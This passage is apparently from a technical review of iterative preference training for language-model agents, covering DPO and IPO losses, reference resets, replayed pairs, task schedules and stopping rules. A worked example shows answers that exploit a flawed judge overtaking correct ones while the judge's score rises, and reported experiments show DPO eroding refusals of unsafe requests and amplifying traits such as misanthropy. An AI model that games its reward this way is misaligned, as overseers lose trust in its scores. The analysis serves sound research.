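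On τ-bench retail, a test of customer-service agents, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% after imitation alone, 41.4% with Agentic-DPO and 40.0% with GRPO. Song and colleagues' method scored 20.9%, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across three runs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as in supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO.

On StableToolBench, where agents call software tools, a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 57.1% with imitation to 90.9%. Chen and Yuille also rewrite each expert trajectory in several formats, for instance with renamed tools. Imitating the rewritten trajectories without the preference pairs reached 83.4%, so most of the gain didn't come from the pairs.

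Agentic-DPO still stops helping after a limited number of rounds. Chen and Yuille drew new rejected actions up to five times. The 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter model did best after one round and then mostly levelled off. The method also counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, even if it would have worked just as well, and its training never includes the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to.

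### More attempts, caps and old answers

Extra actions and attempts bring diminishing returns here too. Chen and Yuille found little benefit beyond two to four proposed actions per point. The best evidence on whole solutions comes from *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model for up to six rounds on about 7,500 problems from either school or competition mathematics, with 10 or 50 solutions to each problem per round.

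They also tested two ways of using the solutions. The first pools the solutions from all earlier rounds with the new ones. The second selects a varied subset. It removes solutions that differ drastically from the rest, since these may be poor, and then repeatedly adds the solution that most increases the set's variety. The table gives single-attempt accuracy and pass@50, each from the best round.

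| Loop | School, one attempt | School, pass@50 | Competition, one attempt | Competition, pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solutions | 70.4% | 97.6% | 17.6% | 58.0% |
| 10, pooled and selected | 70.7% | 97.5% | 18.8% | 61.0% |
| 50 solutions | 71.8% | 97.5% | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| 50, pooled and selected | 72.2% | 97.2% | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Using five times as many solutions raised single-attempt accuracy by about one point. Pooling and selection together added another 0.3 to 1.2 points, but the gain on school mathematics is well within the noise of a test with 1,319 problems.

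With 50 solutions per problem, pooling and selection clearly increased variety, raising the number of distinct word sequences in correct school-mathematics answers by 45%. Sampling 50 solutions instead of 10 without pooling and selection had reduced that number. But the more varied answers didn't solve more problems, and in the loops with 50 solutions, pass@50 was slightly lower with pooling and selection than without. Answers can evidently vary in wording without varying in method, so a loop that preserves varied wording may not preserve the ability to solve new tasks.

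Pooling more clearly helps the supply of pairs. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a task in each round, and solves it 70% of the time in round one and 95% of the time in round two. The new attempts alone have a 40% chance of including both correct and incorrect answers, but the pooled attempts have a 98% chance. Pooling also reduces sampling. Growing a pool from 10 to 60 solutions over six rounds takes 60 solutions per problem in total, compared with 210 if the model regenerates the whole pool each round, and the growing pool preserved more variety. However, the additional rejected answers are mistakes the model may no longer make.

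Caps limit how many pairs one task can contribute. A task with 25 right and 25 wrong solutions has 625 possible pairs, while one with 49 right and one wrong has 49. If a loop used every pair, tasks of medium difficulty would dominate training. Qin, Liu and Liu allow at most five pairs per problem, and fewer if there are fewer than five right or wrong solutions. Pang and colleagues allow ten. Neither group tested its cap against other values, so the right number is a matter of judgement. A cap has little effect late in training, when most tasks produce only one or two failures.

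Gong and colleagues bar any trajectory used in an earlier round, the opposite of pooling. In each round, their agents made five attempts at each of 220 tasks, and supervised fine-tuning used the 10% that the judge rated highest, mixed with an equal amount of general conversation to limit overfitting. A 6-billion-parameter model rose from 10.5% to 47.5% on 95 new tasks and improved steadily over the rounds, despite the very small training set. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ban from those of the strict selection and the added conversations. The ban applies only to the text of an attempt, so a new attempt at the same task can still enter the training data.

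### New information or new weights

Changing how preference pairs are built adds information if it introduces an answer, action or judgement that the training loop didn't already have. Otherwise it only changes how much each existing comparison counts.

| Choice | What it adds | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | A way to solve tasks that the model always fails | Anything new when the same solution returns |
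| More attempts per task | Rare mistakes and rare successes | Solutions far beyond the model's ability |
| Estimated step rewards | Evidence of where an attempt went wrong | Reliable labels from only a few completions |
| Agentic-DPO | The model's current mistakes at each expert step | Situations outside the expert trajectories |
| DRIFT | Users' complaints and new replies | Proof that the new reply is better |
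| Old rejected answers or pooled rounds | Nothing new; keeps earlier comparisons in use | The model's current mistakes |
| CREAM | A second ranking, used only to soften labels | An independent judgement |
| Caps, varied selection and bans on reuse | Nothing new; changes the share of each task or attempt | New mistakes or solutions |

Reweighting can still help more than new information, as it did for Llama 2 with CREAM, where softer labels prevented a loss of about ten points. But neither adds new tasks. If 60 hard tasks supply most of the pairs, better pairs will teach the model more about those 60, and how much that helps on later tasks depends on what those tasks have in common with the 60.

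## Choosing the loss, the reference model and the starting point

Better pairs make each round more informative, but other settings determine how much the model changes in response. The loss determines how long a pair keeps changing the weights, the reference model is the baseline for measuring change in a round, and the starting weights determine which earlier changes carry over.

### Why DPO margins can grow without limit

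On a pair with margin $m$ (beta times the widening of the gap between the two attempts' log-probabilities), the slope of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{DPO}}}{dm} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is negative at every margin, so the push towards a wider margin weakens but never stops, and no finite margin minimises the loss.

| Margin | Loss | Push, compared with the start of the round | Widening of the gap at beta 0.1 |
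|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 54% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 9% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1% | 50 |

The margin has a finite optimum only if the labels for a pair disagree. If people preferred the first of two answers 80% of the time, and the data recorded many such judgements, the best margin would be log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. But *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small dataset can make a divided preference look unanimous, and a dataset with one judgement per pair always does. In a loop with an automatic check, the same attempt wins every time, so collecting more labels wouldn't make the optimum finite.

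"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" shows that when one answer always beats the other, the exact DPO solution gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. The paper includes a toy test with three possible answers, in which the model was trained on one comparison of each pair for 18,000 steps. DPO pushed the probability of the top answer to 1 at every beta tested. Beta therefore changes how quickly the model moves away from the reference model, but doesn't limit how far it eventually moves.

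This leaves room for memorisation. Even after the shopping agent has learned to check a product's options, it can lower the loss on the hair growth pair further by tying that request's wording to one particular click. With billions of weights and only a few hundred pairs, it has the capacity to do this for each pair separately.

Most rounds end long before the margins become extreme, but repeated training on fixed pairs can quickly harm a model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took two chatbots already trained with DPO and trained them further on about 10,000 pairs from the same dataset, making roughly one pass per round. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 12.7% to 13.4% in the first round, then fell to 5.0% in the second. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2%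 to 20.2% and then 21.0%. Zephyr's decline is consistent with memorisation, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause.

### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic function with a squared error:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has widened by exactly $1/(2\beta)$ relative to the reference model, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.5$. If training widens the gap further, the loss rises again and pushes the gap back toward that value.

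The IPO target corresponds to a DPO margin of 0.5, where DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is still 76% of its initial size. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first is always preferred. DPO's exact solution gives the first answer a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO's gives it 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at a beta of 0.1, so under IPO, beta limits how far the model ends up from the reference.

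*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a single target for all pairs pushes too hard on pairs whose answers are of similar quality and too weakly on pairs with a clear winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is relative to the reference model, so a model that meets it exactly may still rank a pair wrongly. If the reference gives the rejected answer a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one, a shift of 5 in favour of the chosen answer still leaves the rejected answer ahead by 3.

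Repeated rounds weaken the protection further, because IPO measures the gap from a new baseline each time the latest model replaces the reference model. At beta 0.1, the gap for a pair that stays in the data for five rounds can widen by 25 instead of 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with two to four possible answers, so their experiments support the mathematics but don't show how much IPO would help an agent trained on a small task set.

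### When the chosen answer becomes less likely too

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss can fall while the chosen answer loses probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed that it occurs with DPO even when each model is trained on one prompt with two one-word answers.

| Model | Chosen and rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Other words that gained |
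|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts. The change is harmless when the probability moves to a variant of the chosen word, but training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can also make it say "Yes".

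This happens because a model picks its next word by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the state along the difference between those two words' vectors. Whatever the vectors share, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out. The remaining direction may match an unrelated or opposite word better than it matches "No".

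For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the score was low. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect. The risky pairs are those whose answers differ in their text but have similar representations in the model, and such pairs may become more common as a loop progresses.

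A second mechanism, the squeezing effect, comes from pushing down text that is already unlikely. Suppose a model gives 90% to the most likely next word, 8% to a good alternative and 2% to the rejected word. A training step of size 1 then adjusts the scores behind these probabilities, with the sole purpose of making the rejected word less likely. The new probabilities are 95.9%, 3.8% and 0.3%, so the good alternative has lost more than half its probability and the most likely word has gained. If the rejected word had started out likely, with the three probabilities at 42%, 8% and 50%, the good alternative would have risen slightly, to 8.4%.

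In a full DPO step, the push towards the chosen word offsets this effect, and cancels it entirely if both words are options at the same point in the text. But once two long answers diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts and no longer cancel. Rejected answers from an old model or another source are the most likely to cause squeezing, because the current model would rarely write them. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the effect to the push against rejected answers. It proposes a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the model is slightly perturbed.

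Displacement can affect more than single words. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests by training them with DPO on pairs of their own responses. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on new requests.

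The score fell on the training tasks too, so this was not overfitting, and the train–test gap would not have shown it. The average log-probability of the chosen answers would have shown it, and takes little compute to record during training. Displacement occurs with one pair, but it does not require a small dataset, and Razin and colleagues cite evidence that more pairs can make it worse.

IPO also caused displacement in those experiments, so a finite target doesn't prevent it. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores did prevent the fall in refusals, and so did keeping up to 15%. A loop with 600 pairs would then have only 30 to 90 left, so a remedy that keeps all the pairs would be more practical.

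### Adding a supervised loss

The usual remedy of this kind adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added term. The term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely, even if the probability of the rejected answer is falling faster.

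Pang and colleagues used this loss with $\alpha$ at 1. In the first round, they compared it with ordinary DPO.

| Subject | Before | DPO alone | DPO with the supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| Science | 77.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 12.5% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

On school mathematics, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO alone and more likely with the added term. Supervised training on the chosen solutions before ordinary DPO did not substitute for the added term, and models trained that way scored 60.3%, 83.5% and 10.5%.

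The effect was even larger for Xiong and colleagues' agents. Without the supervised loss, the score fell from 61.3 to 31.7 on database queries, from 71.3 to 61.8 on WebShop and from 74.7 to 64.9 on ALFWorld. On database queries and ALFWorld, the agents scored lower than they had before any preference training. Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent task has far fewer correct actions than incorrect ones, so making one wrong action less likely does little to determine which other actions become more likely.

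Removing this loss hurt performance more than removing either kind of preference pair. Song and colleagues' loop used DPO without it, which may partly explain why their ALFWorld agent peaked two rounds earlier. The two loops also differed in their preference pairs, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

The supervised term doesn't limit the margin, because the rejected attempt's probability can keep falling towards zero. When the chosen attempts are expert trajectories, the term also trains the model on the same text every round. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the decline but raised the refusal rate less than filtering the pairs did. Adding the term is still the best-supported change to the loss for a small agent task set, because the evidence for it includes three sets of 1,500 to 2,851 tasks.

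### What resetting the reference model does

Replacing the reference model each round has a separate effect, which a short derivation makes clear. DPO aims at the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the first model $\pi_0$ is the reference in round one, then

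$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In round two, $\pi_1$ is the reference, so the same factor applies again. After $k$ rounds with an unchanged reward,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is also the solution for a single round with beta divided by $k$, so five rounds at beta 0.5 allow as much movement as one round at 0.1. If the reference had stayed at the first model, every round would have had the same solution, so later rounds would have changed nothing.

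With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each round multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At a beta of 1, a success rate of 0.50 rises to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and then 0.98 over four rounds. The gains shrink even with an unlimited supply of new tasks and pairs, so a flattening curve alone is not evidence that either is running short.

The derivation assumes that each round reaches its exact solution and that the data cover every possible answer, but neither is true in practice. At beta 0.1, an exact round would multiply the odds of success by about 22,000, and the model would succeed at nearly every task after one round. DPO also uses only which answer won and which lost, and if the same answer always wins, the implied difference in reward is infinite. The formula is therefore a guide to how changes accumulate, with $r$ standing for the limited effect of a short round of training.

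Any flaw in the reward accumulates in the same way. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and score 1, 49% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are wrong but exploit the judge and score 2. With beta at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Round | Correct | Exploiting the judge | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 50% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 71% | 4% | 0.78 |
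| 2 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 |
| 3 | 69% | 28% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 1.75 |

Correct answers become more common for two rounds, then the exploit replaces them, while the judge's score rises throughout. The curve closely resembles the declines that researchers attribute to overfitting, but this model would behave identically on practised and new tasks. The flaw would do much less damage if the exploit scored only 1, the same as a correct answer, because its share would then never exceed 2%.

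Beta and the number of rounds should therefore be chosen together. Doubling beta when running four rounds instead of two would keep the total movement about the same, at least in this idealised case.

### Averaged references and replayed pairs

Another way to slow the movement is to keep earlier models in the reference. In TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue average the weights of all the models so far, including the starting one, and use the result as the reference for the next round. They learn each model's contribution through a small optimisation that favours averages giving chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the contributions across models.

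After three rounds with 10% of the labels wrong, this raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano to 38.8%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary rounds of DPO and 31.6% for a simple average of the models. Without the bonus for spreading the contributions, the learned weights tended to settle on one model, and the win rate over the model before DPO was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

The derivation suggests why an average would help. For simplicity, suppose the reference is an equal average of the log-probabilities of all earlier models, rather than of their weights. The total push after five rounds is then $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15$, or about 2.3 times that of one round, instead of five times. In the example with the flawed judge, 77% of answers would be correct after five rounds and 15% would exploit the judge.

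But slower movement can't be the whole explanation, because even with no wrong labels, TPMM-DPO had a win rate of 70.8% over the model before DPO, compared with 63.9% for ordinary DPO. With 70% of labels wrong, its win rate fell to 46.4%, so averaging can't fix a training loop whose labels are mostly wrong. Fu and Xue tested only one chatbot, so it's unknown whether the method would help an agent with 1,500 tasks.

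Replaying old preference pairs anchors the model through its data instead. Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO on an existing dataset, which they treat as a record of human preferences. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt and scores each one by $\beta\Delta(y)$, where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the answer's log-probability from the model's latest DPO training. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a new pair. Each round trains on a mix of these new pairs and pairs from the original dataset.

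Since the model is in effect judging itself, its errors could build up. The original pairs supply labels from outside the loop. DICE also penalizes length. Without the penalty, chosen answers in the first round averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, and with it the difference was 21 characters.

Over two rounds, DICE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.0 points for Zephyr and 9.4 for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues describe both replay and the length penalty as critical, but these gains come from the whole method, which also includes new answers in each round. When they trained on the original pairs alone, Zephyr fell to 5.0%, so replay is not enough by itself. Replay is also less useful for tasks with a reliable automatic check, because the check already supplies labels from outside the model.

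### Starting each round from the first model

A loop can also discard the previous round's weights and keep only the data they generated. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect). They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, by training it with DPO on 100 pairs. In every later round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Each round trained once on each of 40 to 160 pairs, with beta between 0.025 and 0.4.

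When each round continued training from the previous round's weights, the trait often grew. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive style grew strongly and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misaligned advice barely grew. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although the sentences became much shorter in at least one run. Coherence dropped sharply in three runs that combined low beta with 120 or 160 pairs.

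When each round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a larger dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers also rarely strengthened a trait when it was restarted in the same way.

Roe and colleagues explain that continued DPO keeps pushing the model away from its original behaviour, and the pushes add up. Restarting removes the accumulated changes, but that can't be a complete guarantee. For pairs built this way, DPO's exact solution when restarting is

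$$\pi_j(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the latest model favours an answer twice as strongly as the original, exact training at beta 0.4 would produce a model that favours it almost six times as strongly as the original. Every beta in the experiment was below 1, so exact training would have amplified the traits even with restarts. The protection from restarts must therefore have depended on keeping each round short, which fits the exception with more training. The restarts also reset the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the starting weights alone.

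The experiment is a severe test of drift, because the newer model's answer always won. In a loop with an automatic check, training reinforces a habit only if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. With few pairs, that can happen by chance. Among 75 pairs in which only one attempt shows an irrelevant habit, it would be unremarkable for the habit to appear in the successful attempt 42 times and in the failed one 33 times. If the next round draws its pairs from the same tasks, the same accidental preference may recur, and a model that continues from its previous weights will then strengthen the habit further.

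Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model every round for a related reason, to keep the model from losing skills outside its training tasks. They compared their method with ReST, an earlier loop that continues from the previous round's model. The two methods did about equally well on the training domain, but the restarted model transferred much better to HumanEval. Restarting didn't prevent overfitting to the training tasks, since the loop's APPS score still fell in the second round.

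Restarting also has a drawback when tasks are few, because the restarted model must relearn everything from the current data. A late round may supply only 75 pairs, mostly from the hardest tasks. The loop would need to pool pairs or correct solutions from all earlier rounds so that the restarted model also trains on easy tasks.

Mixing in general data, as Gong and colleagues did, may be a less demanding way to protect other skills, and it is possible whether or not each round restarts from the original weights. Roe and colleagues cite studies in which adding real data to a model's own output prevented model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety. They also suggest alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset, but they have not yet tested this.

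## Dividing tasks between rounds and deciding when to stop

The schedule determines how many rounds there are and which tasks each round uses, while the loss, the reference model and the starting weights determine how a round changes the model. With a fixed number of tasks and attempts, a loop can use every task in every round, divide the tasks between rounds, or use all the tasks and attempts in one round.

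### The same tasks every round, or separate shares

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used a form of iterative DPO to train a chatbot, dividing about 60,000 prompts into three parts and using one part per round. For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored five answers from the current model and one of its own, and answers with clearly different scores formed pairs. The model made at most one pass over the new pairs to prevent overfitting. Each round also replayed a sample of old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before, to keep the model from returning to old mistakes.

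Over three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7.0% to 25.0%. In a second run, with ten times as many prompts split into six separate sets, the win rate was 35.0% after five rounds and 34.4% after six.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three-round procedure with other models. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose in every round, from 31.7% to 45.3%. With Mistral Large rating the answers, Mistral 7B's win rate went from 6.8% to 16.4%, then 14.3%, then 16.3%. New tasks in every round therefore don't guarantee steady progress. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), listeners' ratings of a speech model peaked in the second round, even though people labelled 200 new pairs for each round.

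Replay may be part of the reason separate shares worked. When Tsai and colleagues left it out, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 35.0% instead of 44.9%. Without the length correction, the gap was only 3.5 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, and they trained each version only once. The run with replay produced much longer answers, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on how well the correction works.

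In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) used both schedules, but with different models. In each round, they treated the model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics.

| Model | Problems | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
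| Llama 3.1 8B | A new share of 790,000 each round | 55.0% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mathstral 7B | The same 300,000 every round | 66.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | – | – |

Only the model that reused its problems declined, but this is weak evidence against reuse. The drop of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error on a test of 5,000 problems, and the same model's score on college mathematics was still rising slightly. A set of 300,000 problems is also not small. The researchers had also trained Mathstral on the larger collection and seen no improvement, so the supply of new problems was not the only factor.

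Jiao and colleagues write that repeated training on a fixed set of prompts leads to overfitting. Their evidence comes from programming tasks, where the model's majority vote supplied the expected outputs for test cases. The share of correct test cases rose from 63% to 67% and then stopped rising. This shows a limit on label quality, which could halt progress even without overfitting.

None of these studies trained the same model on the same tasks under both schedules, so for a small set we have to rely mostly on arithmetic. Suppose there are 1,200 training tasks and enough computing power for 9,600 attempts in each of four rounds. Reusing every task in every round allows eight attempts per task, while giving each round a separate share of 300 tasks allows 32. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, about 1,190 tasks per round yield a pair of one successful and one failed attempt with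 reuse, compared with 300 with separate shares. At a 95% chance of success, the numbers are about 400 and 240.

Giving each round a separate share of the 1,200 tasks limits repetition but doesn't add variety, because reusing the full set every round covers the same tasks by the end. It also makes each round's data narrower, which matters little with tens of thousands of tasks. With 1,500, reusing the tasks for the first few rounds seems the better default, since Xiong and colleagues' agents improved for three or four rounds that way. If the training loop can write new problems, neither schedule is needed. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), for example, generates a new set for each round and removes duplicates of earlier problems.

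With separate shares, the model's success rate at the start of each round also serves as a score on held-back tasks, because the model hasn't yet trained on that round's share. This requires no extra test, but the shares must be random and the scorer consistent. In Tsai and colleagues' Llama run, the average rating of the model's answers rose from 3.28 to 4.52 out of 6 between the first and third shares. But the rating of GPT-4o's own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26, even though the way it wrote them hadn't changed. Either the later prompts were harder or the judge gave GPT-4o's answers lower ratings as the competing answers improved.

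### Whether several rounds are worth having

Stopping after one round would prevent any later decline but also give up later gains. On competition mathematics, Singh and colleagues' model scored 41.9% after three ordinary rounds and 40.3% after one round with the same total number of solutions. Two ordinary rounds, with a third fewer solutions, still reached 41.0%.

The advantage of 1.6 points is modest, since each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points on a test of 5,000 problems. On Singh and colleagues' programming problems, the second round lowered the score. Pang and colleagues found a larger advantage for a second round of preference training, which scored 3.2 points higher than one round with twice as many pairs.

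Rosset and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all three rounds together and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The resulting model's win rate was 18.3%, compared with 25.0% for the model trained in three rounds, so the order of training had contributed something beyond the pairs themselves. On MT-Bench, a test with only 80 questions, the single pass did better, scoring 7.70 out of 10 against 7.48.

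Part of that gain may come from letting the model move further from its starting point, since resetting the reference model every round has much the same effect as lowering beta. A single pass with a lower beta might have closed some of the gap.

The length of each round also matters. Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, varying the number of pairs per round while keeping the total constant. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave a higher peak score and more stable training, but the gains were marginal below 20,000 pairs per round. They suggest that shorter rounds help by keeping both the model that writes the answers and the reference model more up to date.

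Shen and colleagues used a batch size of 256, so 20,000 pairs make 78 weight updates, close to the 100-update interval that worked well for Lanchantin and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the reuse of tasks, because the chatbot wrote new instructions for every round. But it suggests that a loop with few tasks would gain little from shorter rounds, since its rounds may already take fewer than 60 updates.

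Rosset and colleagues also suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of samples in each, though they did not test this thoroughly. They warn that a fault in one round's labels carries over into every later round, and that the only way to fix it is to go back to the round where it began. This is a good reason to save the model and data from every round.

### What should end the loop

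*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) proves that there is a best number of rounds in a simple setting, linear regression in which each new model learns from the previous model's predictions. Every round removes some of the noise in the original labels but also some of the real signal, so the error on new data first falls and then rises. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the best round. The setting also differs from a loop with an automatic check, which receives new information each round.

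The simplest rule is a fixed cap on the number of rounds. It needs no validation tasks, so every task can be used for training. But the right number is hard to choose. Song and colleagues' household agent did best after one round and Xiong and colleagues' shopping agent after four, while Tu and colleagues' mathematics model had not declined after six. A cap of two rounds would have lowered the shopping agent's score by 7.6 points. A cap is most useful as a limit on spending, or when there are too few tasks to hold any back for validation.

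If training stops when the validation score no longer improves, the number of rounds can vary with the model and the tasks. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used this approach to train models that describe in words what another language model's internal state encodes. They ran up to six rounds of DPO, stopped when the gain on 2,172 validation texts became small, and kept the model with the best validation score. In their multi-round runs, that model came from round four or five. One 4-billion-parameter model's test score rose from 0.39 before DPO to 0.47 after one round and 0.62 after four, so most of the improvement came after the first round.

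Validation results can also determine when to stop training within a round. Singh and colleagues continue each round's fine-tuning only while the reward on validation problems improves. Zhao and colleagues reserve 10% of each round's preference pairs for the same purpose. If each task supplies several pairs, reserving whole tasks is safer, because otherwise the model trains on pairs closely related to those used for validation.

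A validation score can reveal a decline only in the abilities it measures. By round four, 37% of the 4-billion-parameter model's descriptions contained heavy repetition, up from 1.5% before DPO. Zhao and colleagues selected an 8-billion-parameter model in the same way, and its accuracy at identifying a patient's sex from the internal state fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for answers given without any description.

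Which round is best can also depend on the measure. In Rosset and colleagues' six-round run, the length-corrected win rate was highest after the last round, but the MT-Bench score peaked after the second and then fell almost to its starting value.

A widening train–test gap is not, by itself, a good reason to stop. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics runs, the gap widened while the test score was still rising, so stopping when it widened would have missed some of the improvement. The gap is more useful for explaining a fall in the validation score.

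The number of new pairs takes no extra work to monitor, but a fall doesn't show that the model is overfitting. When Tsai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with GPT-4o as the judge, new pairs fell from about 64,000 to 51,000 and then 27,000, even though every prompt was new. The model's win rate against GPT-4o rose in all three rounds. Setting a minimum number of pairs still makes sense, because a round that yields only a few dozen may not justify the compute used for sampling.

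Some stopping rules are meant to save computing time once progress has levelled off. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026), a language model designs neural networks over 22 cycles. The paper recommends stopping when the designs' average accuracy has improved by less than, say, 0.5 points over three cycles and the share of good designs has stabilised. This rule would have stopped the paper's own run at cycle 18 or 19, with results within a point of the final ones and about 18% less computation.

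A small gain over a short period can be misleading. The shopping agent gained only 0.1 points in its second round, so a rule that stopped at the first small gain would have ended its training there. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) compares stopping methods, including two rules that wait longer, on six 15-round runs. One rule stops when validation accuracy has not improved for two rounds. The other stops when the paper's own measure of how much learnable information a round adds stays below a threshold for two rounds.

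### An example with 1,500 tasks

Suppose we have 1,500 tasks and a separate test set, and the model succeeds on about 70% of new tasks. The table compares different validation sets. The standard errors are for the change in score between two rounds and use Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. The figures for eight attempts assume, as before, that the choice of tasks contributes half as much noise as the model's varying answers.

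| Tasks held back | Tasks left for training | Standard error, one attempt per task | Standard error, eight attempts per task | Likely cost in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,350 | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 300 | 1,200 | 2.6 points | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The last column is a rough guess based on He and colleagues' mathematics agent, which gained 1.9 points when they nearly doubled its tasks from 2,600 to 5,100. Holding back 300 tasks looks like a reasonable compromise. Making eight attempts at each one adds 2,400 attempts per round and improves precision more than holding back another 200 tasks would. If many of the tasks are similar, the errors will be larger than the table shows.

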